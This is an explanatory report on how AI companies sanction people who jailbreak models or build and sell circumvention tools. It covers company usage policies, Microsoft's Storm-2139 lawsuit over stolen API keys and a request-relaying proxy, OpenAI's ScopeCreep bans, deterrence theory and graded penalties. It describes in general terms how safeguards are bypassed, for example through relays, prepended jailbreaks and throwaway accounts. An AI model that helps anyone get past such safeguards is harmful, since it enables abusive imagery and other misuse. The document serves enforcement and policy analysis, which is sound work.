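# Sanctions against people who build or use tools to get around AI safety filters

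## Who gets around AI safeguards, and what companies can do about it

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards, also called safety filters, to stop the service from giving harmful output, such as help with building a weapon or sexual images of a real person. A jailbreak is an input, or a method of producing inputs, that gets a model to give output its safeguards are meant to prevent. A circumvention tool is software, a service or a packaged method for bypassing safeguards repeatedly or on behalf of other people. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all forbid circumvention in the terms their customers accept. They punish it mostly by restricting or closing accounts, and Microsoft has also gone to court.

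A single jailbreak can do a company serious harm. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, temporarily shut off two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government put export controls on them. Masnick (2026) reported on the technology blog Techdirt that a jailbreak had prompted the controls.

### Blocking a request and judging an account

Most people use AI as a hosted service. The model runs on the company's computers, and requests reach it from an app or through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests. The company trains the model to decline certain requests, and these refusals appear as ordinary replies. It can also run classifiers, separate programs that sort text or images into acceptable and unacceptable, on the request, the reply or both. Runway, which sells AI video generation, automatically scans every input and output,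 according to its *Account Suspensions for Usage Violations*. A safeguard can also redirect a request instead of refusing it. Anthropic set up Fable 5 to send suspicious requests to an older model, as Masnick described.

All of this applies to individual requests, so a block stops one exchange and leaves the customer's account unchanged. Account-level enforcement (warning, slowing, limiting, suspending or banning) requires someone to decide that the customer broke a rule, often based on weeks or months of conduct. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page for cloud customers describes a step between the two. If classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs a closer look, Google may log the customer's prompts, solely to examine whether a violation took place.

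The separation matters because a false positive, meaning a legitimate request or user wrongly marked as a violation, does much more harm when it leads to a suspended account than when it blocks a single request. A user whose request is wrongly blocked has to rephrase it, but one whose account is wrongly suspended can lose work and money. When Runway rejects an appeal against a suspension, the customer loses the account, everything stored in it and any refund. So a company can reasonably set its filters to block too much, but only if it does not count every block as an offence. Anthropic writes in its *Usage Policy* that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

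Both levels of control require users to reach the model through the company, which is not necessary with an open-weight model. Anyone can download the model's parameters and run it privately, where the developer sees no requests, has no account to close and cannot recall the copies. The developer can still attach conditions. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* covers a family of health models and any models that others derive from them, and bans attempts to circumvent safety filters. But to enforce the policy, Google would have to find out about a breach on somebody else's computer and then go to court. Open-weight models also limit what a ban from a hosted service can achieve, since the banned person may switch to one. Criminologists use the term displacement for misconduct that moves to another place, method or supplier instead of stopping.

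### Builders, providers and users

Getting around AI safeguards involves a division of labour. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members of one network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, into "creators, providers, and users". The network used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services would do and resold the access. The creators developed the tools. The providers modified them and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. The users ran them, in many cases to make sexual images of celebrities. The same roles exist outside organised crime, and "builder" is a plainer word than "creator" for the person who makes a tool.

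One builder can equip many providers, and one provider can serve many users, which is a reason to act against builders first. Stopping a builder may do less than expected, though, because a tool is usually a file or a text, and other people may keep their copies.

A person's role does not reveal their motive either. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people posted jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit within hours, and a few very active enthusiasts kept public collections of them. These enthusiasts were builders and providers by role. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports that the collections also became a resource for the model developers, who urgently needed people to find the holes in their products. The researchers interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, including professors, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed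 farm. Most were driven by curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm the models might do, and the researchers defined the activity as non-malicious. That definition partly reflects how they found their interviewees. They began with the people most active in public discussion and asked each for further names, which was unlikely to lead them to anyone who kept a jailbreak secret in order to sell it.

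*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a later survey of ordinary chatbot users, found that roughly a quarter of respondents (168 men and 60 women) had jailbroken a chatbot. Their motives were about equally common: 14.2% of the whole sample had wanted to explore the system's capabilities and limits, 13.4% had wanted entertainment, and 13.2% had wanted specific information that the chatbot refused to give. The last group is hard to interpret because it covers both the nurse who is annoyed that a chatbot will not discuss overdoses and the person whom the safeguard was right to stop.

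Most jailbreak attempts seem to take little skill. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats in large collections of real conversations and found the attempts no more complex, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. This fits with most jailbreakers being dabblers. But a simple prompt copied from a forum can still produce something dangerous. Research is another motive for jailbreaking. The paper suggests that academic work may be the only source of truly novel and highly complex jailbreaks, and that a published breakthrough could spread quickly. If so, well-intentioned researchers may produce the most potent jailbreaks.

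Evidence of profit motives and intent to harm comes more from court papers than from surveys. Storm-2139 sold access. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he engineered prompts to defeat the safeguards of its chatbot, Grok, and generated child sexual abuse material. This was apparently the first suit by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced, according to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nobody has a good estimate of how many of the people who jailbreak models mean harm, and those who do have good reason not to answer a questionnaire.

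### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Most of its changes clarify existing rules, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Customers may not intentionally bypass guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". They may not get around a ban by using another account, new or existing, or give access to someone Anthropic has banned. They also may not resell Claude or pass other people's requests through to it by unauthorised means. Vetted customers can apply for adjusted safeguards for some work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

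OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has terser rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards" and, as a separate item, "unsolicited safety testing". Any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models needs approval first. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also ban bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". On its help pages, OpenAI says it may send a warning for attempts to bypass safety filters and may close an account for circumventing "security controls". It does not explain there how a safety filter differs from a security control, although this could determine whether a customer gets a warning or loses the account.

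Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits generating or distributing content that facilitates the "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters". Google may make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services lets customers produce otherwise forbidden content to test its generative models, if they follow its published rules for penetration testing (authorised probing for weaknesses). Microsoft may, at its "sole discretion", withdraw access from a customer it deems to have broken the code.

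The companies' written policies also differ in how sure a company must be of a violation before it acts. Anthropic reserves the right to act when it suspects that a customer may have violated the policy. Google sends its notices once it has confirmed a violation, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. In practice, the companies may not follow this wording closely.

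These rules fit users better than builders because they are conditions of service, which bind people who use the service. Anthropic applies its policy to anyone who submits inputs to its products. Someone who writes a circumvention tool, tests it on an open-weight model and posts it online without ever opening an account has accepted no terms and has no account to lose. If a builder tests the tool on Claude, the testing breaks the rule, but making or publishing the tool does not. Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns is broader. It forbids customers to use Claude to build tools for influence operations, or to market and sell them. The clause on jailbreaking contains nothing similar. The rules cover providers more easily than builders, since they ban reselling and proxying, which is what providers do.

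### The available sanctions

The rules and lawsuits of these companies yield the following range, from mildest to harshest.

| Sanction | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Access continues, and the customer learns that some activity may break the rules | OpenAI, for attempts to bypass safety filters |
| Slowing or limiting | The customer can do less, or do it less quickly | Anthropic |
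| Temporary suspension | No access for a period | OpenAI, Runway |
| Permanent ban | The account closes, and the company may forbid a return under another one | Anthropic |
| Restriction of a wider account | The penalty can reach services other than AI | Google, after repeated violations |
| Civil suit | Damages, court orders, seizure of websites | Microsoft, xAI |
| Referral to police | Possible prosecution | Microsoft |

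The sanctions are ordered by severity, but companies do not always apply them in sequence. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities whenever it detects it, regardless of the customer's record. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access when the company detects someone using its tools to plan violence.

For the account penalties in the table, the company investigates, decides and carries out the penalty alone, but it can reach only its own customers. A civil suit can reach a builder who never had an account, but a judge has to weigh the evidence, and the company eventually has to identify the defendants. Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in December 2024. It won an order that let it seize a website the group depended on, and by February 2025 it had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It was then preparing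 referrals to police in the United States and abroad.

### Three cases and five views

Three invented cases show how differently the same sanction can fall.

A hobbyist who writes horror stories pays for a chatbot subscription. The chatbot keeps refusing to finish a violent scene, so he pastes in a jailbreak he found on a forum, and it works. He uses it on several evenings, doesn't share it, and produces nothing worse than the scene he wanted.

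The researcher, a doctoral student, publishes a free tool that runs a large set of known jailbreaks against a model and reports which succeed. A month before publication, she told the companies what she had found, but she never asked their permission to test. Security teams download the tool, and so do people she knows nothing about.

The seller charges a monthly fee for "unfiltered" access to a well-known model. He adds a jailbreak he bought from someone else to his customers' requests, then sends them through accounts opened in other people's names. He does not ask what his customers make. When the company closes one of his accounts, he opens another.

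All three have bypassed safeguards without authorisation, and under the wording of Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules all three are in breach. Five views compete on what should happen to them:

- Companies should ban the people who make and sell circumvention tools at the first offence, and sue them where they can, because one tool can serve thousands of users.
- Companies should grade their penalties, following a published sequence that starts with a warning and grows with repetition or seriousness.
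- Before arguing about severity, companies should guarantee clear rules, a statement of reasons for each sanction and a real chance to appeal.
- Researchers who test safeguards in good faith should have a safe harbour, a promise that the company will neither punish nor sue them if they keep to stated conditions.
- Companies should rely on identity checks, which would let them give trusted people more freedom and make it harder for banned people to return.

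A company could adopt several of these views together, and their supporters disagree less about the seller than about the hobbyist and the researcher. Much of the dispute is over facts. One question is whether penalties deter people or only take away the accounts they offend with. If they only take away accounts, a ban does little to a seller who can open a new one the same afternoon. It is also unclear whether a warning would be enough for the hobbyist, and whether a harsh penalty would make him stop or only hide what he does. How to treat the researcher depends on whether a company can tell her from an attacker by her requests, which may be identical. All five views also depend on how often companies punish the wrong person, because a high enough error rate would make an otherwise reasonable penalty indefensible.

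## The case for banning and suing tool builders at once

The strict view is that companies should ban builders at the first offence and sue them where they can, because one builder can equip many users. Microsoft has come closest to acting on this view. Its Digital Crimes Unit pursues cybercriminals through the courts. When a court unsealed the company's first lawsuit over AI safeguards in January 2025, Steven Masada, a lawyer in the unit, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that "the weaponization of our AI technology by online actors will not be tolerated". His colleague Richard Boscovich was blunter in an article Microsoft published that May: "if anyone abuses our tools, we will go after you."

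### One builder, thousands of users

One tip sent to Microsoft's lawyers about Storm-2139, the network that resold access to AI services, described a single relay with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the figure in a screenshot, but nobody has confirmed it. For a rough calculation, suppose the relay had 3,500 users who each made ten harmful images a month. Banning one user would prevent at most ten images a month. Shutting down the relay would prevent 35,000 if no user found a substitute. If nine in ten found one, it would still prevent 3,500, as many as banning 350 users who never came back.

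The calculation leaves out the effort each option takes. A ban takes a company minutes and a lawsuit takes months, so a company that could ban 1,000 users with the effort of one lawsuit would do better with the bans, provided those users stayed away. The calculation also counts every user as equally harmful. Microsoft's suit covers seven users, and three of them do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms. Microsoft had no user accounts to ban, though, because the users had used other customers' credentials. It had to act against the suppliers or disable the credentials.

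Microsoft also brought a case against Storm-1152, a business in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its Digital Crimes Unit's operations, reports that seizing the business's websites and servers cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. That is a large effect for one action against one supplier, but Microsoft does not say how long it lasted. The other 40% of sign-ups continued, so either rival suppliers or the same people were still at work.

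Supporters of the strict view also see no use in warning a supplier first. A warning helps someone who has misread the rules or never thought about them, but a person who sells a way past a filter already understands the rule, since his customers pay him to get around it. He would learn from a warning only that the company has noticed him, and he would have time to copy his files and move his customers to new accounts.

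According to Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), the company emails a customer once it has confirmed abuse on its Azure OpenAI service, which hosts OpenAI's models. The customer can then usually explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases. The strict view in effect treats making or selling a circumvention tool as severe in itself, whatever the customer's record.

### Deterrence and incapacitation

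A sanction can reduce misconduct by deterrence, when people hold back because they fear it. It can also work by incapacitation, when it removes an offender's means to offend, even if the offender doesn't fear it. Supporters of the strict view usually claim both effects, but each effect requires different evidence.

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Becker treated offenders as people who weigh gains against risks. In the simplest version, where a person cares only about the average outcome, he offends if

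b > p × f

where b is his gain from the offence, p is the probability that a penalty follows, and f is the size of the penalty. The product p × f is the expected penalty. Take a seller who gains $1,500 from a month's trade and runs a 1% risk of a $100,000 judgment. His expected penalty is $1,000, so he carries on. Doubling the judgment would raise the expected penalty to $2,000 and make the trade a bad bet, and so would doubling the risk. Catching people is expensive, while announcing a harsher penalty costs almost nothing. On this reasoning a company might prefer to catch a few builders and ruin them.

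The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on real offenders in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of capture deters more than the severity of the punishment, and that making long prison sentences longer adds little deterrence. His review mostly concerns police and prisons, so it applies to AI accounts only by analogy. But the likely explanation, that people respond to the risk they perceive, should apply to tool builders too. A builder who thinks nobody will find him has little reason to consider how large the damages might be.

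The Storm-2139 suit shows how far the penalty claimed can exceed the expected penalty. Microsoft claimed $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million, and the same again for supplying the tools. If a defendant in Iran thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of anyone ever collecting, his expected penalty is only $6,250 even on the $6.25 million claim. It would be higher for a defendant in Britain, where collection is more likely. A harsher penalty also gives people more reason to spend money on avoiding detection, which lowers the chance that they will ever pay.

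Incapacitation does not depend on any of these beliefs. A ban or website seizure works at once and lasts until the offender replaces what he lost. A free account may take minutes to replace, while a web address that thousands of customers know may take months. On its page about the Digital Crimes Unit, Microsoft describes its lawsuits largely as a way to make criminals rebuild "at greater risk and expense". In Becker's formula, rebuilding costs reduce b, the net gain, so they can discourage a seller even if he never pays a fine.

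### What happened to Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft's staff found that someone was making sexualised images of celebrities with a customer's API key, a string of characters that identifies a paying customer to the service. The staff cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft later said that customers had left the keys exposed on a public platform.

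According to Microsoft, the network relied on two pieces of software. The first gave users a simple screen for requesting pictures from DALL-E, an OpenAI image model, so that people who could not write code could use a stolen key. The second was the relay, which passed their requests to Microsoft's servers and saved the pictures that came back. The users made thousands of harmful images, and the customers whose keys they used lost money. Microsoft replaced those customers' keys and says the misuse would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024.

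Microsoft had revoked the stolen keys three months before it went to court, but it sued because it expected the group to find more. It filed the complaint under seal in December 2024, as the law firm Akin noted in *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), and the court unsealed it in January. The secrecy gave Microsoft time to seize the group's website before the members knew of the case. People who think a warning gives tool builders a head start would favor this order of events.

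The members reacted quickly. They guessed at the identities of the ten unnamed defendants, and some published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One sent a tip about someone using the alias "Drago", whom Microsoft later named as a defendant. Microsoft adds in its *Digital Defense Report 2025* that some users went silent and that the informants helped its investigation.

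In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, Arian Yadegarnia, Alan Krysiak, Ricky Yuen and Phát Phùng Tấn, and called them the primary developers of the tools. But its diagram of the network lists only Yuen of the four as a creator, alongside an unnamed American, and the other three as providers. Microsoft had also traced the relay's source code to a person in Illinois, probably that American. It dropped its claims against this person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again. The suit therefore names three alleged providers and one alleged creator.

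The amended complaint contains seven claims. Yuen is the most useful example for the strict view, because Microsoft accuses him of adapting and supplying the relay but not of entering its computers.

| Legal claim | What Microsoft alleges | Does it cover Yuen? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering Microsoft's computers without authorisation | No |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), circumvention | Getting past the controls on access to copyrighted software | No |
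| DMCA, trafficking | Making or supplying tools for getting past those controls | Yes |
| Lanham Act, the federal trademark law | Spreading harmful images with Microsoft's trademark in their hidden data | No |
| RICO, the federal racketeering law | Running a joint enterprise by means of fraud | Yes |
| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with Microsoft's computers | No |
| Tortious interference | Using up money in customers' accounts and so disrupting their contracts | No |

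In March 2025 Microsoft referred the Storm-2139 case to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol. The outcome of the referrals is not public. Microsoft's list of operations, which runs to June 2026, includes the seizure in the case but no judgment or arrest. The company does report such results in other cases. Police in Nigeria arrested people linked to RaccoonO365, a seller of kits for stealing passwords, and an Egyptian court gave the sellers of a similar kit two to three years in prison.

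The members' reaction shows that they were alarmed and no longer trusted each other, which must make such a group harder to run. Microsoft presented it as proof of a "powerful deterrent impact", but deterrence means fewer offences, and Microsoft has published no count of stolen keys or harmful images before and after the suit. The users who went silent may have stopped, or may have moved to a channel Microsoft was not watching. The case is better evidence for incapacitation, because the group lost its website and its keys. However, Microsoft warned the court that the defendants would probably start again if they got new ones.

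Critics called Microsoft's earlier lawsuits "whack-a-mole". In *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023), a manager at the company and an outside lawyer respond that a lawsuit can be worth bringing even if the offenders return, because rebuilding costs money and some will decide that it no longer pays. They also concede that in one early operation Microsoft briefly cut off service to people uninvolved in the crime. Both had a professional interest in such lawsuits, but later figures partly support their argument.

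Cobalt Strike is a program that security professionals use to simulate attacks and that criminals use in cracked copies. After a court order in 2023, Microsoft sent hosting companies more than 238,000 takedown notices. Microsoft reports that the average number of servers controlling attacks through cracked copies fell by 68%, and that a server's average life fell from 49 days to 18. The number of servers began to rise again in March 2025, especially in China. Microsoft could keep removing servers, but it could not remove the cracked copies that criminals already had. The same pressure could work on a relay like Storm-2139's, which also needs a server, but a jailbreak short enough to fit in a text message does not need one.

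### A ban on a malware author

AI companies have also banned people for building malicious software with their models. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking programmer, or group, who used ChatGPT to write and repair malware for Windows computers. The malware came inside a fake copy of an aiming aid for video games. Once installed, it could steal passwords and give the attacker continuing access to the computer. OpenAI banned the accounts and got the company that hosted the code to take it down.

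ScopeCreep targeted gamers' computers rather than the safeguards of an AI model, so it is not a case about circumvention tools. Such malware is also much easier to condemn, because it has no honest use on a stranger's computer, whereas a security team can run a collection of jailbreaks to test its own product. OpenAI could also watch the programmer at work because he asked ChatGPT for help with the code. Someone who builds a bypass tool can write it without the target model and needs that model only for testing.

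The ScopeCreep case shows that warnings and bans do little to deter a careful builder. The programmer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement, and then abandoned it. He would probably never have seen a warning, and a ban would hardly have hindered him. Connecting the accounts and removing the code probably did more good. OpenAI says the quick response may have limited the malware's impact, and it saw no sign of widespread distribution. It also points out that the programmer's use of ChatGPT allowed it to find him early.

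### The builder who only publishes code

The whole Storm-2139 suit depends on stolen keys. Without them, Microsoft would have had no customers with drained accounts and much weaker grounds for calling the access unauthorised. The suit is therefore a poor guide to how the law would treat someone who steals nothing and runs no service, but publishes a working bypass tool for anyone to download. Three kinds of law might apply to this person.

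Breach of contract is the weakest claim against a builder who has no account, because he may never have accepted any terms. Microsoft's Storm-2139 suit does not include it. Microsoft did claim breach of contract in May 2026 against another group, which had sold fraudulently obtained certificates for disguising malware as trusted software. Those defendants had themselves opened more than 580 Microsoft accounts, according to internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026), a lawyer's report of the case. Revoking over 200 certificates had not stopped them, and the court took this as a reason to step in. Against a builder without an account, a company might instead claim that he induced its customers to break their contracts, but the closest claim in the Storm-2139 suit depended on money taken from customers' accounts.

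Computer-misuse law mainly covers people who enter systems they have no right to enter. Someone who uses a stolen key clearly does this, but a paying customer who jailbreaks a model has permission to be there and breaks a rule about what he may do. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company could reply that a safeguard closes off part of the system, as a locked room does in an open building. But if the customer's jailbreak is not an offence, it is hard to see how publishing it could be one. In Britain, Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 goes further by making it a crime to supply a tool even if the supplier never touches the target, but only if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it for access that is unauthorised.

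Anti-circumvention law is the closest fit for suing tool builders, since Congress wrote it with toolmakers in mind. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that Section 1201 of the DMCA restricts both making and using devices whose predominant purpose is to bypass controls on access to copyrighted works. A builder can be liable without having an account or any customers, and game companies have used the law against sellers of cheating software. It also let Microsoft sue Yuen over a tool without accusing him of entering its computers.

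The difficulty is that a safeguard may not control access to a copyrighted work. An API key clearly controls access to Microsoft's software. Microsoft argues that its content filters do too, because users who got around them reached parts of the software that were otherwise closed to them. That argument is weak for a jailbreak, because a customer who uses one already has permission to run the software and gains an answer that the company did not want to give. The court granted Microsoft's injunction while all the defendants were still unidentified, so the judge probably did not hear this objection.

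American appeal courts also disagree about whether the bypass must be connected to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit required a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), but the Ninth Circuit did not in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). A request for a forbidden recipe or a violent story usually infringes no copyright. The tool's purpose also matters. The seller in the earlier example advertises "unfiltered" access and could hardly deny what his tool is for. The doctoral student, whose program reports which jailbreaks succeed, can fairly say that its purpose is testing. Even without any legal protection for researchers, a company would have a much weaker case against her than against the seller.

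Suing at once is thus a realistic policy against people who steal credentials or open false accounts and sell what they get. Against someone who only publishes code, a company may only be able to act outside court. It can close the builder's account, if he has one, or ask the website hosting the code to remove it. Yuen kept his version of the relay on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. Neither step affects copies already downloaded. The company can also fix the weakness that the tool exploits, as Microsoft did with the methods Storm-2139's users had found. This disables every copy of the tool at once on the company's own service.

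## The case for warnings and graded penalties

Supporters of graded penalties want companies to publish sanctions that start mild and become harsher when a customer repeats an offence or commits a worse one. Most would accept that a warning would not stop someone like the seller. But most people who jailbreak chatbots seem to be dabblers, and a company that bans them at the first offence loses customers who might have stopped after a warning email. It also loses a way to find out which of them are dangerous.

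### A reason to stop at the small offence

Under a flat penalty, someone who has already broken a minor rule has little more to lose by breaking a serious one. The economist George Stigler made this point in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1970. He wrote that if a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take $5,000. Marginal deterrence is the extra discouragement that a set of penalties provides against moving from a lesser offence to a greater one.

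Becker's formula extends to this choice. Let b₁ and b₂ be the gains from the small and the large offence, and p₁ × f₁ and p₂ × f₂ the expected penalties. A person who cares only about the average outcome prefers the large offence when

b₂ − b₁ > p₂f₂ − p₁f₁

If using a jailbreak and selling one carry the same penalty and risk of detection, selling adds nothing to the expected penalty, so any extra gain is enough to make it worthwhile. Suppose a hobbyist values his account at $200 and runs a 10% risk of detection whatever he does. If the company bans people for either offence, each has an expected penalty of $20. If it only warns users but still bans sellers, the expected penalty for selling is $20 higher than for using, which is a weak deterrent. A ban can never cost him more than the $200 his account is worth to him, so any heavier penalty has to come from lawsuits and referrals to police.

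Stigler added that punishing innocent people weakens deterrence. If a company bans rule-breakers with probability p and customers who follow the rules with probability q, breaking the rules raises a customer's expected penalty by only (p − q) × f, where f is the severity of a ban. If p and q are equal, the threat of a ban gives customers no reason to follow the rules.

Becker's model seemed to favour catching a few offenders and imposing extreme sanctions on them. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* shows that this depends on how enforcers detect offences. If each kind of offence requires its own detection effort, extreme sanctions are usually best for all of them. If one effort detects many kinds of offence, as a police patrol does, the best sanctions are low for minor acts and rise with the harm. Police have to patrol often enough to catch burglars, so litterers also run a fair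 risk of being caught, and a small fine will deter them. A company that scans all its traffic for the worst misuse is in much the same position, because its scans can also catch hobbyists, whom a small penalty should deter.

In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) modelled people who choose how far to go in an activity while the authorities monitor every level of it at the same rate. They concluded that the law should permit some range of very minor acts. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent to permitting such an act is to block the request without penalizing the account.

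### What a second offence reveals

Stigler also explained why first offenders should get lighter penalties. A first offender may have broken the law almost by accident and be unlikely to do it again, so a heavy penalty would be an expense with little benefit. He described choosing a penalty as a statistical problem in which the authorities estimate a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of his conduct, and the estimate improves the longer they watch.

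A made-up example shows how much a second observation can add. Of a company's 10,000 customers, 100 persistently seek dangerous material. Each week the company's monitoring flags 90% of them, along with 2% of everyone else. In the first week it flags 90 of the dangerous customers and 198 harmless ones, so about two in three bans at this stage would hit the wrong person. If the company bans only those it flags again in the second week, it catches 81 dangerous customers and about four harmless ones.

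Waiting for a second flag helps only if the errors are random, and often they will not be. A nurse who asks about overdoses because of her job will ask again next week. If the same 198 harmless customers are flagged every week, a second flag adds no evidence against them. A warning, unlike a silent count of flags, gives the nurse a chance to explain herself before she loses her account.

Waiting also does less harm than it might seem, because persistent offenders are more likely to be caught. If each evening of misuse has a 2% chance of being detected, someone who misuses the service on three evenings has a 6% chance of being caught, while someone who does so on fifty has a 64% chance. This reasoning doesn't apply to misuse that does its damage in a single exchange.

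The opposite of graded penalties is a policy game theorists call the grim trigger, in which a single breach ends cooperation for good. According to *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), one false positive is enough to make cooperation collapse under this policy. Under graduated sanctions, where the penalty depends on the number of past violations, the parties can recover from the mistake. A mistaken ban by an AI company does less damage than the collapse in the model because it ends the company's relationship with only one customer, but it is just as final for that customer.

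### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a general model of enforcement, a pyramid of rising penalties. An inspector starts by trying to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, he sends a warning letter, followed if necessary by a civil fine, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its permanent loss. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. The inspector follows a tit-for-tat strategy, cooperating at first, getting tougher when the firm cheats and relaxing when it complies again.

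The two men based this partly on Braithwaite's interviews and observations in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. He found that managers sometimes acted for profit and sometimes from a sense of responsibility, and that the same person could do both. Managers acting for profit will exploit an inspector who only persuades, while those acting responsibly resent an inspector who assumes the worst, and may stop trying. An inspector who cannot tell which motive he is dealing with can start gently and choose the next step based on how the firm responds.

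Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a single drastic sanction can be too severe to use. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever do it, and the station knows this. The same could be true of an AI company and a large business customer whose product depends on the model. It is less true of individual subscribers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*, so it is evidently willing to use bans.

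The mild measures at the bottom of the pyramid depend on the severe ones at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite expected a regulator with a severe final sanction to settle more cases by persuasion, and they pointed to a study of 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers that they almost never used. They acknowledged that the study could not measure whether those agencies achieved their goals. It shows that regulators do combine persuasion with strong powers, but it is weak evidence that the combination works.

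Tit for tat also requires the regulator to recognise the other player in the next round. A regulator can do this with a coal mine, which has an owner, an address and a licence. The malware author in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case abandoned each account after a single conversation, so he would have looked like a first offender every time. A business that pays for API access under a contract is, like the mine, much easier to recognise.

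### Lessons from shared pastures

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources such as pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, which many people share and where each person's use leaves less for others. Economists had generally expected users to ruin such resources unless the state or a private owner took over. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom compared communities that had lasted with others that had failed, and drew up a list of design principles. The fifth, as worded in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, is that people who break the rules "are likely to receive graduated sanctions", which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Other users, or officials accountable to the users, impose these penalties.

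Ostrom later wrote in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009) that some users will follow burdensome rules as long as they believe most others do. This helps explain how a small first penalty can be enough. It shows the offender that somebody noticed, and it reassures everyone else that they are not the only ones obeying.

A later historical study, *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021), examined the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, England and Spain, all of which had lasted at least 180 years. It found that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom had suggested, and that commoners kept them mainly for immediate threats to the resource. Communities that were free to govern themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind. The study may have missed the mildest sanctions, because archives record formal penalties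 but not informal rebukes from neighbours.

The analogy between Ostrom's villages and AI services is loose. Unlike the villagers, an AI company's customers don't write the rules, can't see one another's conduct and can often return under a new name. Ostrom's work shows that order can last when first penalties are lenient, but the communities she studied had other ways of keeping it.

### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

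OpenAI has documented a ladder for customers of its API, most of which are organisations with users of their own. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the procedure, which the company introduced with its GPT-5 model:

1. OpenAI classifies requests by risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

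OpenAI can also act against an individual user of the organisation's product. The mildest step is to delay a reply, which would normally appear piece by piece as the model produces it. When OpenAI suspects a violation, it may hold the reply back while it runs further checks. The reply starts to appear only if it passes, so an innocent user loses a little time. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

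OpenAI can act against one user only if it can tell that user apart from the rest. Otherwise, a company with 50,000 users could lose access to the model because of one of them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a label that stays the same for each user, and the customer makes it by hashing a username or email address into a string of characters that does not display the original. OpenAI can then trace misuse to one label without learning the person's name.

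In June 2026, OpenAI launched a dashboard where customers can see which of their users' requests OpenAI has blocked, according to the company's *Changelog*. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that developers who reach several models through Vercel's gateway can send safety identifiers to Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI.

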